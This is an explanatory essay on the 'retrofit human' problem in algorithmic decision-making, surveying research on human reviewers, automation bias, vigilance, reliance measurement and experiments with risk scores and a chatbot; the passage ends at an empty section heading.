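# Human-centred design and the "retrofit human" problem in algorithmic decisions

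## What the "retrofit human" problem is

Human-centred design means building tools and systems around what people need, can do and predictably fail to do, and testing them with those people. It matters for algorithmic decisions because courts, hospitals, lenders and benefits offices use software to score, rank or flag people, and often leave the final decision to a person. This person, the reviewer, receives the algorithm's output and may accept, change or reject it. A judge who is given a risk score is one example. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

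A "retrofit human" is a person who has to adjust to a system's limitations when its makers should have adjusted the system to the person. The term covers both people who use the system and people subject to its decisions. For example, a caseworker may learn to describe every family so that it fits a drop-down menu. More seriously, a claimant may have to prove that an automated fraud flag is false.

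The usual worry is that such systems make reviewers passive, meaning that they leave the system's outcome in place without forming their own judgment, even though they are formally free to change it. If reviewers do this, the algorithm's errors reach decision subjects uncorrected, and the institution can still point to a person who signed. How often this happens is an empirical question. Giving up their own judgment is only one of several ways people can adapt to a bad system.

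### The essay behind the phrase

An essay on the technology news site VentureBeat describes "retrofit human" as "adjusting humans to the limitations of the AI system", when designers should adjust the technology to people. It presents the idea as an extension of "technochauvinism", a word that Meredith Broussard coined. The essay doesn't define Broussard's word, which generally means the belief that technical solutions are better for any problem. When a system works badly with the people around it, someone who holds this belief will tend to look for the fault in the people.

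The essay blames designers for being overconfident that the system can give an answer that fits the particular person's circumstances, and for building in no real way for people to challenge or correct its recommendations. The second is a failure of contestability, the practical ability of a reviewer or decision subject to challenge a decision and have it changed.

These failures can occur separately, and each may do little harm alone. A reviewer who can see why a score is crude can quickly correct it, and a well-fitted score with no route of appeal may cause no trouble until the first unusual case. The failures do more harm together, when an output leaves out something important about a person and the reviewer knows what is missing but has no practical way to act on it.

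The account so far suggests that reviewers are passive, and some of the essay's evidence supports this. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann asked people to judge human and automated advisers in a luggage-sorting exercise. People considered an automated "novice" more reliable and trustworthy than a human novice, which the essay interprets as deference to the algorithm whenever the human has lower standing. But the same people considered a human "expert" more trustworthy than an automated expert, so their deference depended on whether the human was a novice or an expert.

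These ratings also measure trust, which is an attitude, whereas passivity is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates attitude from behaviour. The distinction matters because a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

The essay also cites evidence that points away from deference. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants could not tell how accurate a risk assessment was and did not adjust their reliance to its performance. In a study by Megan Stevenson, bail judges who received risk scores changed their decisions little and drifted back towards their old habits. To explain the judges' behaviour, the essay suggests that people may ignore a score if they cannot question it and do not have to answer for rejecting it.

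A judge who ignores the score still forms her own view, so she is not passive in the sense above. But she cannot find out when the score deserves her attention, and the same design fault could lead another reviewer to follow it blindly. People who cannot question an output may obey it, ignore it or use it erratically, so a theory that predicts only obedience will miss some cases.

The decision subject may lose out in all of these cases. The VentureBeat essay points out that an algorithm makes a decision look more objective to an untrained observer even if it had no influence on the judge. This harms a defendant who wants to contest his bail, even without a passive reviewer, because the decision seems to rest on data but actually rests on the judge's habits.

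### Taking people as they are

Don Norman, a pioneer of user-centred design, gave designers a principle opposed to retrofitting. In *Smarter together*, an essay for the consultancy Deloitte, Guszcza (2018) paraphrases it as requiring AI to "accept human behavior the way it is", not the way designers wish it were.

Guszcza illustrates the problem with a taxi ride that required driving down a single major boulevard. The driver got lost because he was following garbled directions from a smartphone app. The retrofit response is to tell drivers to pay more attention. Guszcza also starts from the observation that people follow the app, but he would change the app rather than the driver. He suggests that a "low confidence" warning on the screen might have nudged the driver to use the common sense he already had.

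The principle also applies to decision subjects. Guszcza describes an algorithm that the state of New Mexico adopted to flag people who were relatively likely to be collecting unemployment benefits improperly. The highest-scoring claimants were many times more likely than average to be doing so, but most of them were still false positives. Cutting off benefits based on the score would have hurt many people in need. The state instead tested pop-up messages that claimants saw while filling in their weekly certification. The most effective message told them that 99 out of 100 people in their county report their earnings accurately, and by Guszcza's account it halved improper payments. This approach arguably also works on the people and leaves the algorithm unchanged, but the officials took the score's limits into account and did not cut off innocent claimants because of false positives.

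Norman's principle also raises a problem for the retrofit critique itself. The VentureBeat essay's model is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false and was reprimanded for it. A designer who accepts people as they are cannot count on every reviewer to act as Petrov did. Telling reviewers to think critically about each output, while changing nothing else, is arguably another retrofit, because the person must still supply whatever vigilance the system needs. Guszcza asks for more than an instruction. He wants algorithms to come with measures of confidence and reasons in intuitive language, and organisations to set guidelines on when to override and to teach users the tool's assumptions and limits.

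Guszcza also thinks that overconfident people override predictive algorithms more often than they should. Where possible, he would use human judgment in designing the algorithm and then take people out of the case-by-case decisions. He makes exceptions for decisions such as parole, where procedural justice requires a judge, and for decisions with too little historical data to train a reliable algorithm. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. His position differs from that of the VentureBeat essay, whose main complaint is that people have too little power to overrule algorithms. If people in a particular job are bad at overruling the algorithm, a design can give them less to do and still be human-centred.

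### In the loop and on the loop

Institutions that keep a person involved usually describe the person's role with a loop metaphor. A human in the loop must act before the system's output takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run without them and can step in.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at the next, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux think it is a change of kind. If the person does nothing, the output has no effect at a gate but stands with a switch.

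*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of human oversight: in-the-loop control, on-the-loop monitoring, and "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. In line with common usage, it ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest, though also the slowest. It also says that in-the-loop approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high, and that approving every action is impossible by construction for software agents that plan and act across a long task.

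Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A person who must click "approve" on every decision is in the loop by definition, however little thought goes into the click, but this alone does not make them an overseer.

Oversight is worth having because the overseer would resist a bad output. If a reviewer would approve any output, a bad one gets through just as it would with no reviewer, and the review adds only a delay and a signature. By contrast, someone on the loop who watches attentively and never steps in may be doing the job perfectly, because they would have intervened if an output had been defective. As long as the outputs are good, though, their record will be identical to that of someone who wasn't paying attention.

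Attention is not quite enough either. A reviewer who is to catch a system's mistakes needs some view of the case that does not come from the system. Baum and Laux take a judge with a recidivism score as an example of someone who keeps that independence: she weighs the score beside her own legal reasoning and her impressions of the case. They contrast her with a hospital clinician who has worked for so long with an early-warning system that its models have reshaped how he sees danger in a patient. He may be conscientious and still share the system's blind spots. (Whether real judges stay as independent as the one in the example is an empirical question, and the example does not settle it.)

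Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that effective oversight depends on how much overseers can find out about the system, how much their interventions can change, whether they can stay attentive and follow up on problems, and what reason they have to take the role seriously. Without these, they warn, overseers may rubber-stamp the outputs and bear responsibility for outcomes they could not effectively influence. This is a clear case of the retrofit human problem, because the organisation has fitted a person to the system as someone to blame.

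### Why agreement does not show passivity

How often reviewers agree with an algorithm is limited evidence of rubber-stamping, because they may be agreeing with it when it is right or when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the algorithm when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

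These words describe a reviewer's behaviour but not its cause. Two common explanations for over-reliance are automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants.

Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, so each override either corrects an error or introduces one. Two reviewers work through the same 100 cases.

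| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 76 | 80 |
| Right outputs overridden | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement with the algorithm | 92% | 92% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 88% |

Both reviewers agreed with the algorithm 92% of the time, but B's overrides were more accurate. All eight of B's overrides caught errors. Four of A's corrected wrong answers and the other four changed right answers to wrong ones, so A was no more accurate overall than the algorithm alone. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would think the two reviewers equally compliant.

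Each override moves the final accuracy one point up or down. With eight overrides, the result can be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and B has reached the top of that range. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an algorithm is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their final accuracy can be 100% or 33.3%, depending on whether they override only its errors or only its right answers.

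Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this gap to separate two sources of loss. One is relying on the algorithm too much or too little overall. The other is relying on it in the wrong cases. To measure the second, they ask what an ideally rational decision-maker would score if forced to rely on the algorithm exactly as much as the real person did. In a simplified version for the table, with the agreement rate as the level of reliance and enough information to recognise the errors, that score is 88%. A falls eight points short of it through choosing the wrong cases to override. B loses nothing that way, and could improve only by overriding more often. (Over-reliance in this framework means a level of reliance above the best one, which differs from the case-by-case sense given above.)

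Accuracy does not reveal passivity either. A third reviewer, C, who clicks "accept" 100 times without reading would agree with the algorithm 100% of the time and score 80%, the same as A, who may have thought hard about every file. B could have worked out each case from scratch and happened to reach the algorithm's answer in 92 of the 100 cases.

A better measure of over-reliance requires knowing what the reviewer thought before seeing the output. Suppose A wrote down an answer first, and in 10 of the 16 cases where A accepted a wrong output, that answer was already the same wrong one. The algorithm failed to correct A's error in those ten cases, but it did not cause it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts as over-reliance only the cases in which a person starts with the right answer and switches to the wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Where the first answer already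 matched the advice, the study treats reliance as impossible to infer.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments compared only the final decision with the advice, and ten others also took the first answer into account, roughly as described above. Eight of the 22 reported an agreement rate, but Raees and Papangelis note that this does not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

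Outside the laboratory, it may be impossible to fill in even the rows of the table. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come back for trial, so it cannot tell whether the score that recommended detention was wrong. Most workplaces also don't record what a person would have answered before seeing the output. Twenty of the 22 experiments did collect this first answer, but asking for it is itself a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting an output. It pushes participants to form their own judgment, whereas a caseworker who opens a file with the score already on the screen gets no such push. The experiments may well understate how passive people are at work.

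## Theory: why people are poor supervisors of reliable machines

Long before anyone scored benefit claims, computers took over the running of chemical plants and power stations, and the people who had worked the controls stayed on to watch. A caseworker who opens a file with a score already on the screen has the same kind of job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this change affects people. Her paper is five pages long and mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and writers on human oversight still start from it.

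### The leftover job

Bainbridge observes that designers may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to get rid of them. She notes that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. Her main point is that designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rest. Those remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit what people are good at.

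Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the computer may handle the controls like a novice. He also can't easily tell whether a strange reading means that the plant has a fault or that he misjudged his last adjustment. And he takes over only when something is already wrong, when he needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

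Skill at diagnosis fades in much the same way. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argues that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through using it and seeing the result. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day were living off skills their operators had acquired under manual control, which the next generation would not have. (Researchers have since reported a loss of skill among endoscopists who got used to AI assistance.)

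Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge calls this knowledge "working storage". It consists more of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process and expects to need again than of raw readings. Building it takes time, so manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer in a hurry acts on very little information.

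Bainbridge sees a more serious irony in monitoring an automated system than in taking over when it fails. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it does the job well. If programmers can fully specify the rules, the computer applies them too quickly, and to too many factors at once, for a person to follow. The operator can't check each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no good basis for deciding which results to accept, which is why Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task".

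Her theory predicts that operators will supervise badly, but not necessarily that they will defer to the machine. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connects this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, and says that one of the worst kinds of job is very boring and very responsible but gives no chance to acquire or keep the skills the responsibility requires.

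The remedies Bainbridge considers take time and money. Operators could run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures can't cover every case either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely give operators practice.

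Speed matters less in a benefits office than in a control room, because a disputed claim will usually still be open hours later. It matters a great deal in financial trading, where many more trades may go through while someone is still diagnosing a failure, as Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) point out in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* But a benefits office gives its staff less feedback than a control room does. A plant operator who makes a bad correction soon sees the output swing, while a caseworker who wrongly accepts a fraud flag may never hear about it, and so misses the feedback through which, on Bainbridge's account, skill develops.

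### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, a limit she takes from Norman Mackworth. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and asked people to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback improved performance, and amphetamines improved it temporarily.

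Mackworth's result is milder than Bainbridge's wording suggests. She describes monitoring for unlikely abnormalities as "humanly impossible", but his watchers still caught most of the double steps at the end of the session. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues only that perfect vigilance over long periods is impossible in theory. That is enough to rule out any design whose safety depends on a person never missing anything.

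The decline also varies with the task. When 48 men watched a simulated air-traffic display for two hours, those with four or eight targets on the screen got no worse, while those with sixteen took longer and longer to notice the critical signals. This fits a classification that *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) credits to Parasuraman and Davies, in which the demands of the task affect how likely the decline is, how soon it starts and how large it becomes.

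Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines during a long watch. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) describes the predominant view, that watching uses up a limited pool of attention, and a rival view, that the mind wanders. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the question as open after more than 75 years.

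People who report fewer targets may not be seeing less. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the evidence mainly through signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well he can tell a target from a non-target) from his response criterion (how much evidence he wants before he reports a target). Detections can fall because sensitivity drops, because the criterion becomes stricter, or both. A break may help someone whose sensitivity has dropped. But someone whose criterion has become stricter may have learned that targets are rare, and in signal detection theory an ideal observer also requires more evidence for rarer events.

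These experiments apply most directly to a human on the loop, who may sit for hours with nothing to do. A reviewer in the loop has to respond to one file after another, so declining vigilance is a weaker explanation for failures in that role.

### Where the attention goes

Busy people neglect to monitor automation too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a typical experiment, people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. They miss many of the system's failures if its reliability stays constant, but far fewer if it keeps changing. The problem largely disappears when the gauges are their only job.

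On this account, the complacent person is dividing limited attention between tasks, often in a way that works. A pilot who ignores a steering task can see the steering get worse, but a reliable automatic system usually does fine when ignored, and each time it does, the neglect seems a little more justified. A caseworker with forty files, a ringing phone and a score that is nearly always right is under the same pressure to leave the score unchecked.

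Parasuraman and Manzey use attention to explain automation bias as well. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error), or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). Looking at the evidence doesn't always prevent a commission error, because people can look at a document without taking it in. The effects appear in both experts and novices, and practice alone doesn't remove complacency. Adding a second reviewer may not help much either, because people tend to make less effort on a task they share.

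Bainbridge quotes an older, contrary finding by H. W. Sinaiko that people were willing to let a computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If competition for attention were the only factor, people should have deferred most under heavy loads. Bainbridge takes the finding to show that operators' opinions of the computer's abilities also matter. Under pressure, someone who trusts a system hands it more work, while someone who doubts it may take work back.

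### Losing the picture

Supervisors can lose situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, defined as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system. With full automation, people perceived the basic facts about as well but understood the situation less well, and they were slower to decide once the system failed. The loss was smaller when they made part of the decision themselves. Similarly, a reviewer may read every page of a file and still not understand the case, because she never had to work out what the pages mean together.

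A person's understanding therefore depends partly on how much of the decision they handle themselves. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies this mathematically. It uses the "oracle machine" from computability theory, a program that runs by itself except when it sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the program does not count as one.

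Chiodo and colleagues call the person's role trivial monitoring when the program makes no real queries. The program computes a fixed function of its input (a total function), and the person can only let the result through or halt it. In an endpoint action, the program makes one real query, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction. In an involved interaction, the program makes several real queries, possibly with no limit set in advance, and does more computation between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction. For example, a driver is doing trivial monitoring if a route planner offers her one route to accept or reject. She has an endpoint action if it offers several routes to choose from, and an involved interaction if it asks her when to leave, where to stop and what kind of road she prefers.

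This differs from the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop. An official who can only accept or reject an output is doing trivial monitoring, even if nothing happens without her signature. If she may also substitute her own answer, she formally has an endpoint action, but if she never does so, the decisions are the same as under trivial monitoring.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is possible. Each real query gives the person some idea of what the program is doing, so that one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But involved interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. When a person makes only one choice, at the end, her contribution is clear, but after thirty exchanges with the program it may be impossible to say which of them produced a bad result. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explainability and responsibility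 unavoidable.

They also recognise that people "do not operate like abstract oracles". In principle, a program could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice at the end from just over a million options, but nobody could use such a list. So they pair the formal scheme with a catalogue of failures, which may lie in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures. The formal scheme still holds the person fixed while the set-up around them varies. Bainbridge's argument challenges this assumption, because an operator who has not had to make a decision all year will make a worse one when it is needed.

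### When checking doesn't pay

Someone with perfect attention and undiminished skill might stop checking anyway, because it isn't worth the trouble. A simple model shows how. A reviewer checks an output if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking.

Suppose that a check takes a reviewer 1 unit of effort and catches 70% of errors. Each missed error is as bad for the reviewer as 50 units of effort, perhaps because it leads to a reprimand or a reopened file, and as bad for society, including the decision subject, as 200 units. The agency then replaces an algorithm that is wrong in 4% of cases with one that is wrong in 2%.

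| | Older algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Reviewer's expected gain from a check | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Does the reviewer check? | Yes | No |
| Errors left at the end | 1.2% | 2% |
| Total cost to society per case | 3.4 | 4.0 |

With the older algorithm, a check is worth 0.04 × 0.7 × 50 = 1.4 to the reviewer, which is enough to justify the effort, so she checks. She misses three in ten of the errors, so 1.2% of all cases are decided wrongly. With the better algorithm, a check is worth only 0.7, so she stops checking and all of the algorithm's errors go through, which raises the share of wrong decisions to 2%.

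More wrong decisions do not necessarily leave society worse off, because the reviewer saves the effort of checking. If each missed error caused society a loss of only 100, the total loss, including the effort of checking, would be 2.2 with the older algorithm and 2.0 with the better one, so the change would be worthwhile. The totals are equal when the loss per missed error is 125. At 200, the total is 3.4 with the older algorithm (1 for checking and 2.4 for the remaining errors) and 4.0 with the better one, all from errors, so the change leaves society worse off.

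The reviewer bears only part of the loss from an error, so she stops checking too soon. She stops once the error rate falls below about 2.9%, although checking is worthwhile for society until the rate falls below about 0.7%. Not checking at 2% is therefore complacent only when judged by society's stakes. If the new algorithm's error rate is below 1.7%, society still does better with it and no checks than it did with the old algorithm and a check on every case. A smaller improvement, to between 1.7% and 2.9%, leaves society worse off because it is enough to make her stop checking but not enough to make up for the lost checks.

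If the agency could get her to keep checking the better algorithm, the total would fall to 2.2. It could do this by reducing the burden of each check below 0.7 or by raising her loss from a missed error above about 71. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy. Making her better at catching errors would not be enough by itself, because even if she caught every one, the benefit of a check would only equal its burden.

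The agency could also plant errors. If it planted one in every hundred cases, and missing it was as bad for her as missing a real one, she would face an error rate of nearly 3% and start checking again. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators will then stop trusting it. But in this example she starts checking again because she trusts the system less, so whether the loss of trust is harmful or helpful depends on whether people trusted the system too much to begin with.

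The model assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, when in many offices nobody does. It also keeps the catch rate at 70% however rare errors become. If Bainbridge is right about fading skill, a reviewer who seldom meets an error will catch fewer of them, which would make the result worse. But the model also makes the result look worse than it needs to be by having the reviewer treat all cases alike. Suppose she can see which fifth of the cases are doubtful, and the better algorithm is wrong in 8% of those and 0.5% of the rest (still 2% overall). She then does best to check only the doubtful fifth, which leaves 0.88% errors at a total cost of about 2.0. This is better than checking everything, so the bad result depends on errors being hard to predict. Experiments such as Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's with recruiters can test whether people behave at all like this.

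### Deferring to a better judge

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a check never does harm. If an algorithm judges better than its reviewer, many of her corrections will be mistakes, and leaving its decisions alone is sensible.

The psychologist Paul Meehl supplied much of the early evidence that statistical rules can predict as well as experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) he collected between sixteen and twenty studies that compared the two on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. The rule did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000, statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly ahead in only a few. One reason is that people, unlike a formula, don't give the same fact the same weight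 every time.

A very small rate of human error can reverse the result of the checking model. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the better algorithm's correct outputs. The final error rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.6%, and the total cost of checking rises from 2.2 to about 4.2. That is slightly more than the 4.0 cost of letting everything through, so on these numbers society would be better off if she stopped checking.

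Meehl did think people should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose a professor goes to the cinema every week, and a formula predicts with high confidence that he will go tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury will keep him at home and is too rare for the formula to have taken into account. But people override formulas too often, as Guszcza also thinks, and the unjustified exceptions can reduce accuracy by more than the justified ones improve it.

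The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues propose a rule for institutions on similar grounds. They doubt that anything cures complacency once a tool is right most of the time, but they argue that complacency poses almost no danger when a tool is so reliable that, like an automatic gearbox, it needs no supervision. In high-stakes work, they therefore think an institution should normally wait until a tool is significantly better than a proficient human at some part of the task, then let it do that part without interference and give people the parts they do better. They would also allow a plainly mediocre tool, with great caution, because its users will stay wary and treat it as one more opinion, but they worry about tools that fall between these two levels.

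New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, for example, planned a system that could approve simple claims but not decline any. Staff would decide every claim it didn't approve. This design made it safe to defer to the system, because only staff could decline a claim and a wrong approval would cost little, given that the scheme accepted about 96% of claims anyway.

One weakness of the rule is that Zerilli and colleagues treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as almost the same standard. Their examples of tools that may be approaching it include a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts. The program was still wrong one time in four. Whether a person should interfere with such a tool depends on whether she can recognise some of its errors. A tool can be far more accurate than its reviewer and still benefit from her corrections,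 so the relevant comparison is between the tool alone and the tool with a reviewer.

A reviewer who defers to a tool with good reason can look identical to a passive one, since both accept whatever appears on the screen. But the first has formed a judgment about the tool, though not about the case. She or her institution knows how the tool has performed on similar cases, and how people did on the same cases without it. Bainbridge's operator could ask only whether a result looked acceptable, but a reviewer with a record of past results can answer that question even when nobody can follow the computation.

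Officials can't tell whether a tool is reliable by assuming that somebody has tested it. The AI Now Institute reported in 2018 that a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., had been in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, because people had long assumed that it had been rigorously validated. The officials who relied on it had no way of knowing whether it was a good tool.

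Deference is also justified only while the reasons for it hold. A sensible reviewer will stop deferring if the tool's accuracy drops, or if the file in front of her contains a decisive fact that the tool doesn't consider. She needn't recheck every case for this, because her institution can audit a sample, as long as someone would act on the findings. And she defers only on the question that the tool answers. A score may predict better than any judge whether a defendant will miss his trial, but it can't settle how high the risk must be to justify jailing him.

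All of this requires someone to find out how the cases ended. If an agency cuts off every claimant its model flags and investigates none of them, its staff have no good reason to defer to the model, even if it is excellent.

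## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Bainbridge's argument and the checking model both predict what people will do with a reliable machine. Experimenters can test these predictions because they know the right answer to every case and can choose which cases the machine gets wrong.

### Gauges, CVs and bail

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved tracking a target and watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The gauges were always right, and the aid was nearly always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59% of the time, while students with no aid noticed the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, even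 though it contradicted their training and the gauges.

The figure for missed events is more convincing because it has a comparison group. The unaided students' results show that the events were easy to notice, so having the aid must have led the others to miss them. The 65% has no such comparison, since a student without an aid has no wrong recommendation to follow.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later tested something close to the checking model, in which a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions because the reviewer stops checking. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, gave some of them an algorithm's recommendations, and randomly varied the algorithm's quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. The result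 came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Recruiters with the worse algorithm also got better at using it over time, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from learning, which the checking model leaves out.

Participants in Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiments adapted much less to the algorithm. In 2019 Green and Chen asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read short profiles of defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Other participants made similar predictions about loans. Green and Chen paid more for accurate predictions and tried several ways of presenting a risk score. None of these presentations enabled participants to judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, or to adjust their reliance on the score to its accuracy.

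In a companion experiment, participants who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The participants were crowd workers, not judges, but they appear to have formed their own estimates and combined them badly with the score rather than passively accepting it.

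### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all. The researchers gave people a chatbot and secretly decided when it would be wrong, so that they could separate the effects of good advice from those of bad advice. They used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

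Each participant answered seven puzzles. People in the chatbot groups could open a GPT-4o chat beside each puzzle and ask whatever they liked, but they were free to ignore the chat or its answer. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one. Those with a chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

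Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone uses an outside tool, such as a calculator, as part of their own reasoning. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is statistically better than the person.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people answered correctly, including those where they left the chat closed.

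| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The follow rate of 79.8% overstates the harm the chatbot did. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong in the first experiment, people opened the chat on about 53 and gave its wrong answer on about 42. But they made only about 14 more mistakes than people who had no chatbot. So roughly two-thirds of the time that people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. This isn't surprising, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to give on their own. If over-reliance means only that advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, it happened on closer to 14 puzzles in 100 than 42.

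With access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% without one. If they behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, access would improve their accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 36% of puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 69% right, compared with 95% if they copied its answer every time. Most of that shortfall would come from puzzles where they never opened the chat, and under-reliance would lower their accuracy far more than over-reliance.

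Shaw and Nave's experiments are good evidence that people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they stop thinking, because the recorded answers reveal little about how hard people had thought. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every followed error as surrender, whether the person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading.

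The chatbot made people more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it did not fall reliably among people who had received more wrong answers. A reviewer who feels sure about a case is unlikely to look into it further. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence followed wrong answers less often.

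### Hurry, money and feedback

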